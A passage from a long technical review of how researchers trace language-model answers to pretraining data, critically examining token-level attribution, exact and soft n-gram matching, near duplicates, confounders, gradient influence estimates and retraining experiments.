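|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied math | 67% | 47% | 45.5% | 15.8% |
| Formulas | 52% | 44% | 41.0% | 20.9% |
| Counting | 52% | 66% | 21.0% | 10.1% |
| Capitalization | 65% | 65% | 17.2% | 10.0% |
| All tasks | – | – | 31.2% | 14.2% |

The local source was the most common in every row. On the two mathematical tasks, its share fell when the problems were rare, and Li and colleagues think the model may then turn to broader reasoning strategies. They repeated the analysis for applied math and capitalization with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and the local source was again the most common, accounting for 42 to 57 percent of the wrong tokens.

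Random choice is a weak baseline. The wrong token in a calculation is usually a number, whereas a random choice often lands on a word such as "killed". In "Today Rick killed 3 * 3 = 9 wolves", picking one of the three numbers at random would find the wrong "3" a third of the time. Li and colleagues don't report how STIM compares with picking a number at random or picking the token the model was least certain about, either of which would be a fairer test.

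The labels are also less reliable than they seem. As a check on VersaPRM, Li and colleagues point out that GPT-4o found a wrong token in all but 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the selected steps. But they told GPT-4o that the step was wrong and that it had to choose at least one token, so it would probably have marked something in a correct step too.

The scores also contain a smaller inconsistency. Li and colleagues report recall at one, which they define as 1 if the top-scoring token is wrong and 0 otherwise. That is the same quantity as precision at one, yet they give 28.8 percent for recall and 31.2 percent for precision. The difference is too small to change the conclusion, but one of the two calculations must differ from its published definition.

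### The reversal between ordinary and rare problems

Correct steps had higher STIM scores than wrong ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on rare problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to how well familiar patterns fit the problem. In an ordinary word problem, the common continuation is often the right one, but in an unusual problem, following it produces a common number where a less common one belongs.

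The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. These are the average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on applied math and capitalization together:

| Problems | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.392 | 0.356 |
| Rare | 0.443 | 0.468 |

Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, and tokens from the same step are not independent. If each of the 400 solutions behind an average counted as one observation, and scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.018, so the difference of 0.025 on rare problems could easily be chance. The comparison also involves different kinds of steps, because in correct solutions the researchers examined the step with the lowest VersaPRM score, wherever it occurred.

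*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025), a study of digits, supports the general idea with a better control for difficulty. The researchers found that small digits are much more common than large ones in olmo-mix-1124, the corpus behind OLMo 2. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list, and it first copied out that number. Copying 8.26 is no harder than copying 1.05, but the model copied 1s and 2s more accurately than 8s and 9s. The researchers also tested six open models on arithmetic tasks whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, and the skew was even stronger in the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer.

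To test for a causal link, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favored the digit 1. This corrected some mistakes. For example, one model had answered 161 when dividing 5,856 by 366, but gave the correct answer, 16, with the neurons off. But the change also made some correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy moved by between −1.4 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and task. They don't report switching off other neurons for comparison, so any small disturbance may have produced some of the same corrections. The copying test is stronger evidence, though it does not show that the skew comes from the training text.

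### What a high score can mean

A STIM score is the highest of three correlations, so it tends to be positive even when the rankings are unrelated. With 20 candidates, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The highest of three independent chance correlations averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.19, and would reach nearly 0.5 in one case out of twenty. The three correlations share the model's ranking, so they are not independent, which lowers the chance average somewhat. The averages of 0.36 to 0.47 in the table are well above what chance would give, so the scores are not pure noise. But many scores for individual tokens must be within the range of chance, and the "dominant" source for such a token means little, because each of the three sources would come out highest a third of the time at random.

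The way STIM selects context also favors the local score. The generated token must follow the matched run somewhere in the corpus, so its count is never zero. If none of the other 19 candidates ever follows that run, they all tie at zero, the generated token ranks first in both lists, and the correlation is √(1/7), or 0.38, whatever the order of the rest. Such cases may well be common, because in tests of the ∞-gram model, more than half of the tokens in human text had a matched context with only one continuation in the corpus. The other two scores have no such minimum. They also rely on co-occurrence counts from infini-gram's public server, which samples frequent terms, and the resulting noise pulls the scores towards zero. The method itself therefore probably accounts for some of the local source's lead.

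Word frequency may also explain part of STIM's scores. Common tokens tend to have higher model probabilities and to co-occur more often with almost anything, which raises all three correlations. STIM does not subtract the correlation with frequency, so a high score may not reflect a memorized association with the context.

The score also depends very little on which token the model chose. If no counts are tied, swapping the model's top two candidates changes a correlation over 20 tokens by less than 0.03. In the "pitanga" example, if "6" was the second candidate and the model had correctly ranked it first, the local score for the same context would still have been at least 0.78. A score of 0.81 therefore shows that the model's ranking of 20 candidates resembles their ranking by corpus count, but it can't show that the phrase "appearing 5" caused the mistake.

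### The corpus behind the counts

Li and colleagues took their counts from infini-gram's index of Dolma 1.7, which they describe as OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. That description appears to be mistaken. Ai2 pretrained the OLMo 2 models on olmo-mix-1124, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025). About 95 percent of that corpus comes from DCLM-Baseline, a different web collection, and less than 3 percent comes from Dolma 1.7, mainly academic papers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) also lists olmo-mix-1124 as the pretraining data and states that the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens of it, a little more than one full pass.

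For common phrases this may not matter much, because whichever of "appearing 5" and "appearing 8" is more frequent in one large web corpus will often be more frequent in another. It matters more for mathematics. After pretraining, Ai2 trained the model on samples from a second mix, which included 10.7 billion tokens of mostly synthetic mathematical text and the training problems of GSM8K. The ordinary word problems therefore closely resemble material used late in training, while the binary versions presumably do not. Counts from Dolma 1.7 leave this material out, and would also miss text like the combinatorics calculation that Liu and colleagues traced to OLMo 2's post-training data.

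Another mismatch is that the index uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits, while OLMo 2's tokenizer keeps up to three digits together. A search for "appearing 5" in the index therefore also counts "appearing 50" and "appearing 500". A one-digit candidate always gets at least as high a count as any longer number that begins with it, so the corpus ranking favors short numbers.

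Infini-gram now offers an index of all the training data for the 13-billion-parameter assistant model. This index may not have been available when Li and colleagues did their work. Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* dates the Dolma 1.7 index to June 2024 but gives no date for this one. Repeating the analysis with it would be a fairly simple way to find out how much the choice of corpus matters, but nobody appears to have done so.

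### Whole answers and single tokens in GSM8K

STIM scores were highest on the mathematical tasks, including GSM8K, although Wang and colleagues found no significant distributional memorization on GSM8K. The two results are compatible because distributional memorization compares correct answers across questions, while STIM compares 20 alternatives at a single position in the model's own output, which may be incorrect.

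Suppose a model always ranks its 20 candidates in the order of their corpus counts, so every STIM score is 1. It could still give its first choice a probability of 0.9 in a problem with rare phrases and 0.4 in a problem with common ones. If this happened often, the correlation across problems would be negative.

The models also differed in ability. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 solved 82 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with about 3 percent for the models that Wang and colleagues tested, so the missing correlation is weak evidence about how a capable model chooses each number. High STIM scores also do not mean that OLMo 2 recalls whole solutions, since a model can apply a general method and still tend towards common numbers when it makes a mistake. That would be consistent with Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents demonstrating a procedure influence calculations.

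## What exact matching misses and what it miscounts

Phrase counts are a proxy for a model's relevant exposure, which nobody can count directly. Relevant exposure is all the training text, whatever its wording, from which the model could have learned what a test item requires. For the question about the river in Vienna, it includes every passage that states or implies the answer, in any language.

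An exact search misses some of this text:

- **Paraphrases.** "The Austrian capital lies on Europe's second-longest river" supports the answer but contains neither "Vienna" nor "Danube".
- **Translations.** "Die Donau fließt durch Wien" states the fact in German.
- **The same problem with other numbers.** A worked example about a baker who sells 240 of 655 rolls teaches the subtraction needed for the grocer's apples.
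- **Renamed variables.** In a program, "total = total + price" and "s = s + p" can be the same instruction.
- **The same words in different tokens.** "DANUBE" in a heading is a different token sequence from "Danube".

It also counts text that has the right words but doesn't help:

- **Phrases that share a document by accident.** A travel directory may list hotels in Vienna and, much further down, boat trips in the Danube delta in Romania.
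- **Words with two senses.** "Yen" is a currency but also a longing, and there is a Vienna in Virginia.
- **Denials.** A page may contain the words "Sydney is the capital of Australia" only to say that this is a common mistake.
- **Boilerplate.** If a website prints "Danube cruises from Vienna" at the bottom of 40,000 pages, the pair gains 40,000 documents, though the model presumably learns little from most of them.

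Exact matching can only undercount copies of a particular sentence, because it misses reprints with a curly quotation mark or a different line break. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which uses infini-gram to count copies of sentences from books, therefore treats each count as a minimum. Its sentences have 10 to 16 words, long enough to be specific to one book but short enough for copies to match exactly. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) ignores matches of fewer than five words because so many are coincidences, but most names and trivia answers are shorter than that.

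### How many matches are irrelevant

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. They found these documents with entity-linking software, which works out which person, place or thing a name refers to. They read one such document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something relevant, and the remaining 40 percent were no help.

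Irrelevant matches would not affect a rank correlation if they made up the same share of the count for every question, but that share probably varies. "London" must appear in far more irrelevant documents than "Ouagadougou" does, so counts for questions about famous places are probably the most inflated.

Gu and colleagues found a much lower share of questions with only coincidental matches. The two figures are compatible because one genuine match is enough to keep a question out of that group, even if its other matches are coincidental.

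Counting an entity's other names is easier than excluding irrelevant matches. For example, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* adds up the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." This works for a known list of names but not for descriptions such as "the Austrian capital".

### Near copies

Models also learn wording from inexact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them to the training data of four small models. They calculated how many exact copies would have made each passage equally easy to detect by membership inference. An altered version with 10 tokens replaced had the effect of 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced still had the effect of 0.13 to 0.19.

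Such near copies are common. In SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 copies in which about 10 percent of the tokens differ. If each near copy is worth 0.6 of an exact one, they add the equivalent of 1,800 exact copies, and the exact count captures only 36 percent of the total. The ratio of near to exact copies also varies between passages, so including near copies can change how passages rank. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the same researchers found that almost 30 percent of the repeated sequences they collected from the Pile had a near copy with at most four changed tokens, and 10 percent had as many near copies as exact ones.

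Shared tokens mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacement words that preserved the meaning made an altered passage only slightly more effective than random ones did. But the experiment used small models and measured memory for wording, not facts. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compared the parameter updates that a document and its rewritten versions would produce in different models. The similarity of these updates depended mainly on surface features such as language and capitalization in smaller models, and more on meaning in larger ones. A translation may therefore act as new text for a small model but partly as a repeat for a large one, so the same matching rule is unlikely to suit both.

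### Completing text that was removed from training

Researchers often need to decide whether a text was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual criterion, n-gram membership, under which a sequence x is a member of a dataset D if x shares at least one n-gram with any document in D. If n is the full length of x, only exact copies count, while a smaller n also counts partial matches.

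They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and prompted them with the first 25 tokens of every training document. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared an n-gram with any of these 50-token sequences, trained a model from scratch on what was left, and repeated the test.

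| Length of n-gram | Share of corpus kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (exact copies) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Models with 774 million and 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The 100-token results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model match the 50-token ones to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error, so they provide no further support.

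The new model could still complete some sequences because the corpus contained near copies of them. The researchers checked a few of these sequences at random and found near copies of every one. One sequence came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages print with small differences in wording and capitalization. Many others were website templates in which only a title or date changes. After the stricter filters, most of the sequences the model could still complete were easy to continue without having seen them, such as the alphabet or the ten times table.

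No value of n separates seen from unseen text well. Removing exact copies leaves enough near copies for the model to complete 40 percent of the sequences, but removing all 5-gram matches deletes almost a third of the corpus, much of it presumably unrelated text that shares a common phrase. The 40 percent figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary prose, because the researchers tested only the openings of documents, where websites tend to put template text.

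A second set of experiments showed that someone can deliberately hide a text from an n-gram search. The researchers chose three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made 2,000 altered versions of each text and gave existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a little more training on them.

| Alteration | Could the models then complete the original? |
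|---|---|
| short pieces of the text, padded with random tokens | mostly not with 25-token pieces; some models could with 100-token pieces |
| random tokens in place of some of the originals | yes, even the smallest model when half were replaced |
| random switches between capital and lowercase letters | generally yes |

Changing the case works because "THIS Is A stRing" and "This is a string" have very different tokens. Larger models generally did better with the same alterations.

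Replacing half of a text's tokens does not hide it completely. If each token has an independent 50 percent chance of being replaced, 2,000 versions of a 250-token text should still contain about 470 runs of ten original tokens, but almost certainly none of 25, so a search for 10-grams would find the text but a search for 50-grams would not. These datasets are also artificial, since their makers needed the original text to produce them, so the retraining experiment is better evidence about ordinary corpora.

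### Tracing code with renamed variables

Programmers often rename variables when they reuse code, which causes particular trouble for OLMoTrace because it searches for the longest word-for-word matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested how highly OLMoTrace ranks the true source of a snippet among 100,000 candidates. Before the search, each word of more than three characters that appeared at least three times in the snippet had a 20 percent chance of being replaced throughout by a random string.

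The paper compares OLMoTrace with its own hybrid method, which uses an embedding model to select 100 candidates and then compares short sequences of characters. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the true source. It is 100 percent if the true source is always first and 25 percent if it is always fourth.

| Snippet length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
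|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 120 | 53.4% | 95.4% |
| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace improves with longer snippets, but much more slowly than the hybrid method up to 60 tokens. If "total" becomes "x7" in the line "total = total + price * count", the longest piece that still matches is "+ price * count", which many other programs may contain. A seven-token snippet rarely includes a renamed word, so OLMoTrace can usually match all of it. A 60-token snippet contains about 16 names, and each renamed one interrupts a match, leaving short fragments that appear in many files and do little to identify the source. The hybrid method loses only the character sequences that overlap a renamed word and can still use the rest, even if they are not adjacent.

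The comparison probably favors the hybrid method, because its figures seem to come from a test that applied the renaming step to only half the snippets. But this could explain only part of the gap. At 60 tokens, even with a perfect score on the unaltered half, the hybrid method would need about 79 percent on the other half to average 89.6, and OLMoTrace scored 44.3. The paper did not test code that does the same job with different instructions, which would be harder for both methods.

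### Gaps in the index

A search can also fail because the index does not cover all of the model's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, an error Ai2 has since fixed. A search of the pretraining corpus would have missed these copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* warns that a count of zero needs a further check.

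Using the wrong corpus, as Li and colleagues apparently did, may not matter much for trivia. Kandpal and colleagues compared the counts for TriviaQA questions in five corpora, including the Pile and Wikipedia, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora.

Repeated passes over the same documents also cause miscounts. If an index stores each document once, a page that the model trained on three times gets the same count as a page it trained on once. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* deals with this by counting names in the training data up to each saved checkpoint, which also excludes text the model has not yet trained on.

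### Soft matching with SoftMatcha 2

One remedy for missed text is to search for similar phrases as well as identical ones. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built a search engine that does this for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens and allows for replaced, added and missing words. It compares words by their embeddings, much as Wang and colleagues compared phrases. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity of the i-th pair of words, the similarity of two phrases of equal length is

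1 − log_β(1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85. The terms in the sum are 29.2 and 3.0, and the logarithm of 33.2 to base 10,000 is 0.38, so the phrases have a similarity of 0.62. This is just below the lower of the two word similarities, so one poor match gives the whole phrase a low score however well the other words match. Each added or missing word lowers the score further, but words such as "the" lower it less.

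With 20 possible words at each position, a ten-word query has about 10 trillion variants, too many to list in advance. SoftMatcha 2 instead builds the variants from left to right and drops any beginning that does not occur in the corpus. For "olympics gold medal", it finds words similar to "olympics", extends each with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that never occur, and then moves on to "medal". In tests, each extra word multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without such shortcuts. Over nine extra words, the number of lookups grows by a factor of about 1,800 instead of 2.6 million.

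Each lookup is also fast because it needs one disk access instead of dozens. The index contains a sorted list of short phrases, and a sample of that list, kept in memory, shows which part to read.

| | SoftMatcha 2 | infini-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Index for 1.4 trillion tokens | 21.6 TB, with the text | 9.9 TB, without the text |
| Time to build it | 53.8 hours | 61.2 hours |
| Exact search, 95 percent of queries within | 0.34 ms | 11 ms |
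| Soft search, 95 percent of queries within | 278 ms | – |

These times are for queries of up to ten tokens on a machine with 128 virtual processors and about a terabyte of memory. The main extra requirement is disk space.

Small differences in wording or spelling can greatly change a count. The phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in the corpus, while "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times and "olympic gold medallist" 22,506 times. An exact search for the first phrase finds less than 1 percent of all occurrences of the three.

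The gain was much smaller for whole test questions. Yoneda and colleagues checked 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks and flagged a question if at least 80 percent of its ten-token phrases had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact search flagged 338 questions, and soft search added 36. The researchers reviewed the additions by hand and classified 18 as reworded questions, 11 as templates with changed numbers and 7 as false alarms.

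Most of the 18 differ from the test question only in punctuation or a word or two. In one of the templates, the test question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The corpus contains the same problem with 139 and 19, followed by its solution.

Some of the classifications are debatable. A question about the ethics of archaeological research counts as reworded because a passage about a burial dispute mentions the same US law, although the passage does not contain the question. "What is 123 / 8?" counts as a template match for a page about 163/4, but finding the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55 counts as a false alarm when the corpus has 30 and 56. Because there are so few cases, classifying a handful differently would noticeably change the 81 percent precision the researchers report.

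### What soft matching still cannot see

SoftMatcha 2 compares individual words in order, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", as its developers acknowledge. It should also have trouble matching "The Danube flows through Vienna" with "Vienna lies on the Danube", and it cannot match an English sentence with its German translation. It can still match a false sentence to a page that corrects it, since the page may quote the sentence word for word.

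Soft matching can also return irrelevant text. For the query "olympics gold medalist", it gave "olympics silver medalist", a different achievement, a similarity of 84.8 percent, but gave "olympic gold medallist", a variant spelling of the query, only 82.0 percent. Such matches may be harmless in a search for copied test questions, but a count of evidence for one fact could end up including evidence for another.

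The hardest cases are semantic duplicates, training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues give the example of two Python functions that flatten a nested list, one using a loop and a stack and the other calling itself. Common filters missed many of the duplicates they had found for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A search for shared 13-grams caught 6.1 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 percent of the MBPP ones. Ai2 had already filtered the data for test questions, which had probably removed the easiest cases.

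Spiesberger and colleagues looked for these duplicates by comparing embeddings of longer passages and having a language model judge the closest pairs. They embedded only 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, embedding the 6.7 terabytes that SoftMatcha 2 searches would take over seven weeks.

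## Whether the matched text caused the answer

Even a search that found every relevant passage and nothing else would show only that the model could have learned from those passages. They caused the answer if the model would have answered differently, or less confidently, without them. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model on changed data. Retraining is so expensive that most studies of pretraining data report correlations instead.

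### Common causes

A correlation between counts and correct answers can come from a confounder, something that affects both, and the obvious one here is fame. Many documents mention a famous river together with its city, and many others connect the river to bridges, battles and neighboring countries. Sources also tend to agree about a famous river and spell its name the same way. All of these can help a model answer, but a count of documents that contain both names doesn't measure them.

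The table below uses invented data for 200 questions, half of them about famous subjects. A question has "many" matching documents if more than 1,000 documents contain both its subject and its answer.

| | Few matching documents | Many matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Famous subjects | 8 of 10 correct | 72 of 90 correct |
| Obscure subjects | 18 of 90 correct | 2 of 10 correct |
| All questions | 26 of 100 correct | 74 of 100 correct |

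Accuracy is nearly three times as high with many matching documents as with few, and the correlation between having many documents and a correct answer is 0.48, stronger than most of the correlations Wang and colleagues found. But the model answers 80 percent of the questions about famous subjects correctly and 20 percent of those about obscure ones, regardless of how many documents match. If it learned the answers from other text, deleting the matching documents would not change its answers.

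In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), Oji, Braun and colleagues trained an English model further on Persian text after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. Among facts that the model knew in English, its accuracy in Persian still rose with the subject's frequency in the original Persian text. It reached 49 percent for subjects with 100,000 to 1 million mentions, although the model had seen none of those mentions. The likely reason is that subjects common in Persian text are often common in English text too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall in several languages and attributes this to memorization, but the study removed no text, so it cannot rule out a common cause of this kind.

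Word frequency is another confounder because, as with the STIM scores, common words tend to have both higher probabilities and higher co-occurrence counts. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared metaphor novelty scores with surprisal, the negative log of a model's probability for a word. In the smallest standard Pythia model, the correlation peaked at 0.62 after 128 training steps and fell to 0.46 by step 7,000. The word's frequency in the training data alone gave a correlation of 0.63.

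Some evidence suggests that how often two names appear together matters beyond how often each appears. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy also correlated with the number of documents mentioning just the question's subject or just the answer, but these correlations disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a linear formula reproduces the way a model represents relations such as a country's currency. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence counts, compared with 0.66 for subject counts and 0.59 for object counts. The paper calls the measure "causality", but the term refers to edits inside the model, not to changes in its training data.

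Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions with few matching documents are harder in themselves. On questions typed into Google, people were most accurate when there were few matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This makes it unlikely that confusing questions explain the models' pattern. But the people had the necessary background text in front of them, so the check cannot show whether famous facts are easier to learn for other reasons.

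### Gradient products

An influence estimate is a cheaper substitute for retraining. It uses gradients, lists that give the rate at which a loss changes with each of the model's parameters. If g_d is the gradient for a document and g_t the gradient for a test answer, one training step on the document changes the loss on the answer by about

−η × (g_d · g_t),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has two parameters, g_d is (2, −1), g_t is (3, 1) and η is 0.01. The product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the loss on the answer falls by about 0.05, and the answer's probability rises by about 5 percent of its previous value.

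Wang and colleagues summed these products over evenly spaced checkpoints of the Pythia models. They measured the loss only on the answer phrase, both in the document and after the test question. For each test item, they compared 50 random documents that contained both phrases of a pair from the task-gram table with documents chosen only because they contained the answer phrase.

Documents with both phrases had more influence on average than documents with only the answer phrase in trivia, MMLU and translation, with the smallest gap in translation. At the largest model size, influence was highest for trivia. These results agree with the correlations, and the frequency of the answer phrase can't explain the gap because both groups of documents contain it. But documents with both phrases also share more wording with the question, and *Under the Influence* (2026), a test of influence estimates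 for pretraining, cites earlier work suggesting that such estimates depend largely on surface structure.

The experiment also doesn't show that additional documents make an answer more likely, because it averages over 50 documents whether a pair occurs in 60 documents or 60,000. All the documents came from phrase searches, so the experiment could not test whether differently worded text was more influential. Wang and colleagues did not report influence for the GSM8K word problems, where an independent check would have been most useful.

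Comparisons between tasks are also doubtful because the product depends on the size of both gradients, and a gradient is small when the model already predicts the phrase well. A document that helped teach the model an answer early in training can therefore appear to have almost no influence later.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change a prediction

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared raw gradient products with better estimates and ordinary text search. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, and had it complete 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, every method ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and most also ranked all 365 million passages in C4.

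They used two measures. The first is the mean reciprocal rank of passages that state the fact, given here on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the average change, in percentage points, in the probability of the correct answer after one extra training step on a passage. They took this step from the finished model separately for each of the ten highest-ranked passages.

| Method | Rank score, Wikipedia | Effect of a step, Wikipedia | Rank score, C4 | Effect of a step, C4 |
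|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Text embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| Raw gradient products | 0.064 | +0.35 | 0.003 | +0.04 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, scales all gradients to the same length and gives less weight to components common to all the test questions. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages often ranked first because they have large gradients. The raw products for C4 include one of TrackStar's other corrections. The problem with large gradients casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' estimates, though they avoided part of it by using several checkpoints and only the answer phrase in each document.

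BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages it found changed the model's prediction less. Even Wikipedia sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points. Many of the passages that TrackStar preferred supported a guess at the answer. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. For a prompt about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam.

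Someone counting co-occurrences would attribute the first answer to documents that mention both Shumye and Addis Ababa, but the model may have guessed it from the name. Chang and colleagues found partial matches more often for rarer facts. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40 percent of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent at least partly matched one of the names.

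The extra training step does not directly measure which passages the model learned the fact from. The model had already been trained on the whole corpus twice, and a sentence that repeats a fact it has already learned will change it little. TrackStar also has a built-in advantage, because it ranks passages by gradients from the same finished model that takes the step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fact-stating passages were unimportant earlier in training. TrackStar's top-ranked passages stated the fact more often with larger models and longer training, so counts of fact-stating passages may suit stronger models better.

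An October 2026 benchmark uses invented facts to avoid uncertainty about sources. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that repeated information and distracting text make gradient methods worse at identifying the documents that contain a fact. Scoring individual tokens and combining only the highest scores improves the results.

### Influence on facts and on calculations

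Ruis and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate in their comparison of facts and calculations:

influence = g_t · H⁻¹ g_d,

where H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters change. The result approximates what would happen to the answer if the model were retrained with slightly more weight on the document. The exact calculation is impossible for billions of parameters, so they approximated H and left out the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text.

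Worked answers to calculations had little influence even when the sample contained them. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that answered individual steps but did not rank among the 500 most influential. By contrast, in questions about the slope of a line, documents showing the method in code or formulas ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents in this way.

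Ruis and colleagues consider the alternative explanation that the models may retrieve answers from documents so rare that the sample missed them. This is unlikely for arithmetic as simple as 7 − 4 = 3. A more serious possibility is that the attribution method underestimates the influence of short answers. A document's score covers all of its 512 tokens, so a single line of arithmetic adds little to the score, while a page about Mount Everest may discuss the mountain throughout. The token-level results in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* make this more plausible. Such a bias would weaken the finding that worked answers have little influence, but not the finding that documents explaining how to solve the problems have a lot.

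To check their estimates, Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. They did not repeat this with pretraining data, so the assumption that the estimates predict the effect of retraining remains untested there.

### Common and rare instructions

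Wang and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. They expected an instruction resembling the pretraining data to encourage memorization and help with trivia, and an unusual one to encourage generalization and help with mathematics. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions repeatedly, and after each attempt it received the average count of their 3-grams in the corpus. For OLMo on trivia, the 3-grams in the common version appeared an average of 5.6 million times in the corpus, compared with 43,000 for those in the rare version.

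| Model | Trivia, common wording | Trivia, rare wording | GSM8K, common wording | GSM8K, rare wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 17% | 9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Pythia-Instruct, 6.9 billion | 23.5% | 23.2% | 6.3% | 7.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 28.7% | 23.2% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 36.4% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| OLMo-instruct, 7 billion | 29% | 10% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

All ten differences are in the predicted direction, but those for GSM8K are tiny. The test has about a thousand problems, so scores of 2.6 and 2.8 percent differ by about two correct answers. Even the largest difference, 1.6 points, is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two runs are independent. The five models don't provide five independent tests, because each corpus had only one pair of instructions.

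The trivia differences are mostly too large to be chance, but the instructions differ in more than frequency. The common version for OLMo specifies "a single word or concise phrase", and the rare one specifies "a clear and specific word or brief phrase". Answers had to match an accepted answer exactly, so a model that responds to "clear and specific" by adding detail will lose points even if its answer contains the right fact. Comparing several common and several rare instructions with the same meaning would have been a better test.

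Later work gives little support to the idea that rare wording helps with mathematics. In *Adam's Law*, rare wording lowered GSM8K scores, but Lu and colleagues rewrote the questions instead of the instructions. They also had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated frequency from word counts in public sources. The test method can also change the apparent effect of frequency. White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones in sentences that test whether a verb can drop its object. Accuracy fell by 3 points when they compared sentence probabilities and by 14 points when the models answered yes or no.

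The main limitation of these experiments is that they change the prompt but not the training data, so they can show that wording affects an answer but not which documents the model learned the answer from.

### Removing documents and retraining

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues directly tested whether documents in the training data cause a model to answer correctly. They had found that the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered about 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when ten documents contained both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did. For the test, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, deleted all documents with both the subject and the answer for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on the rest.

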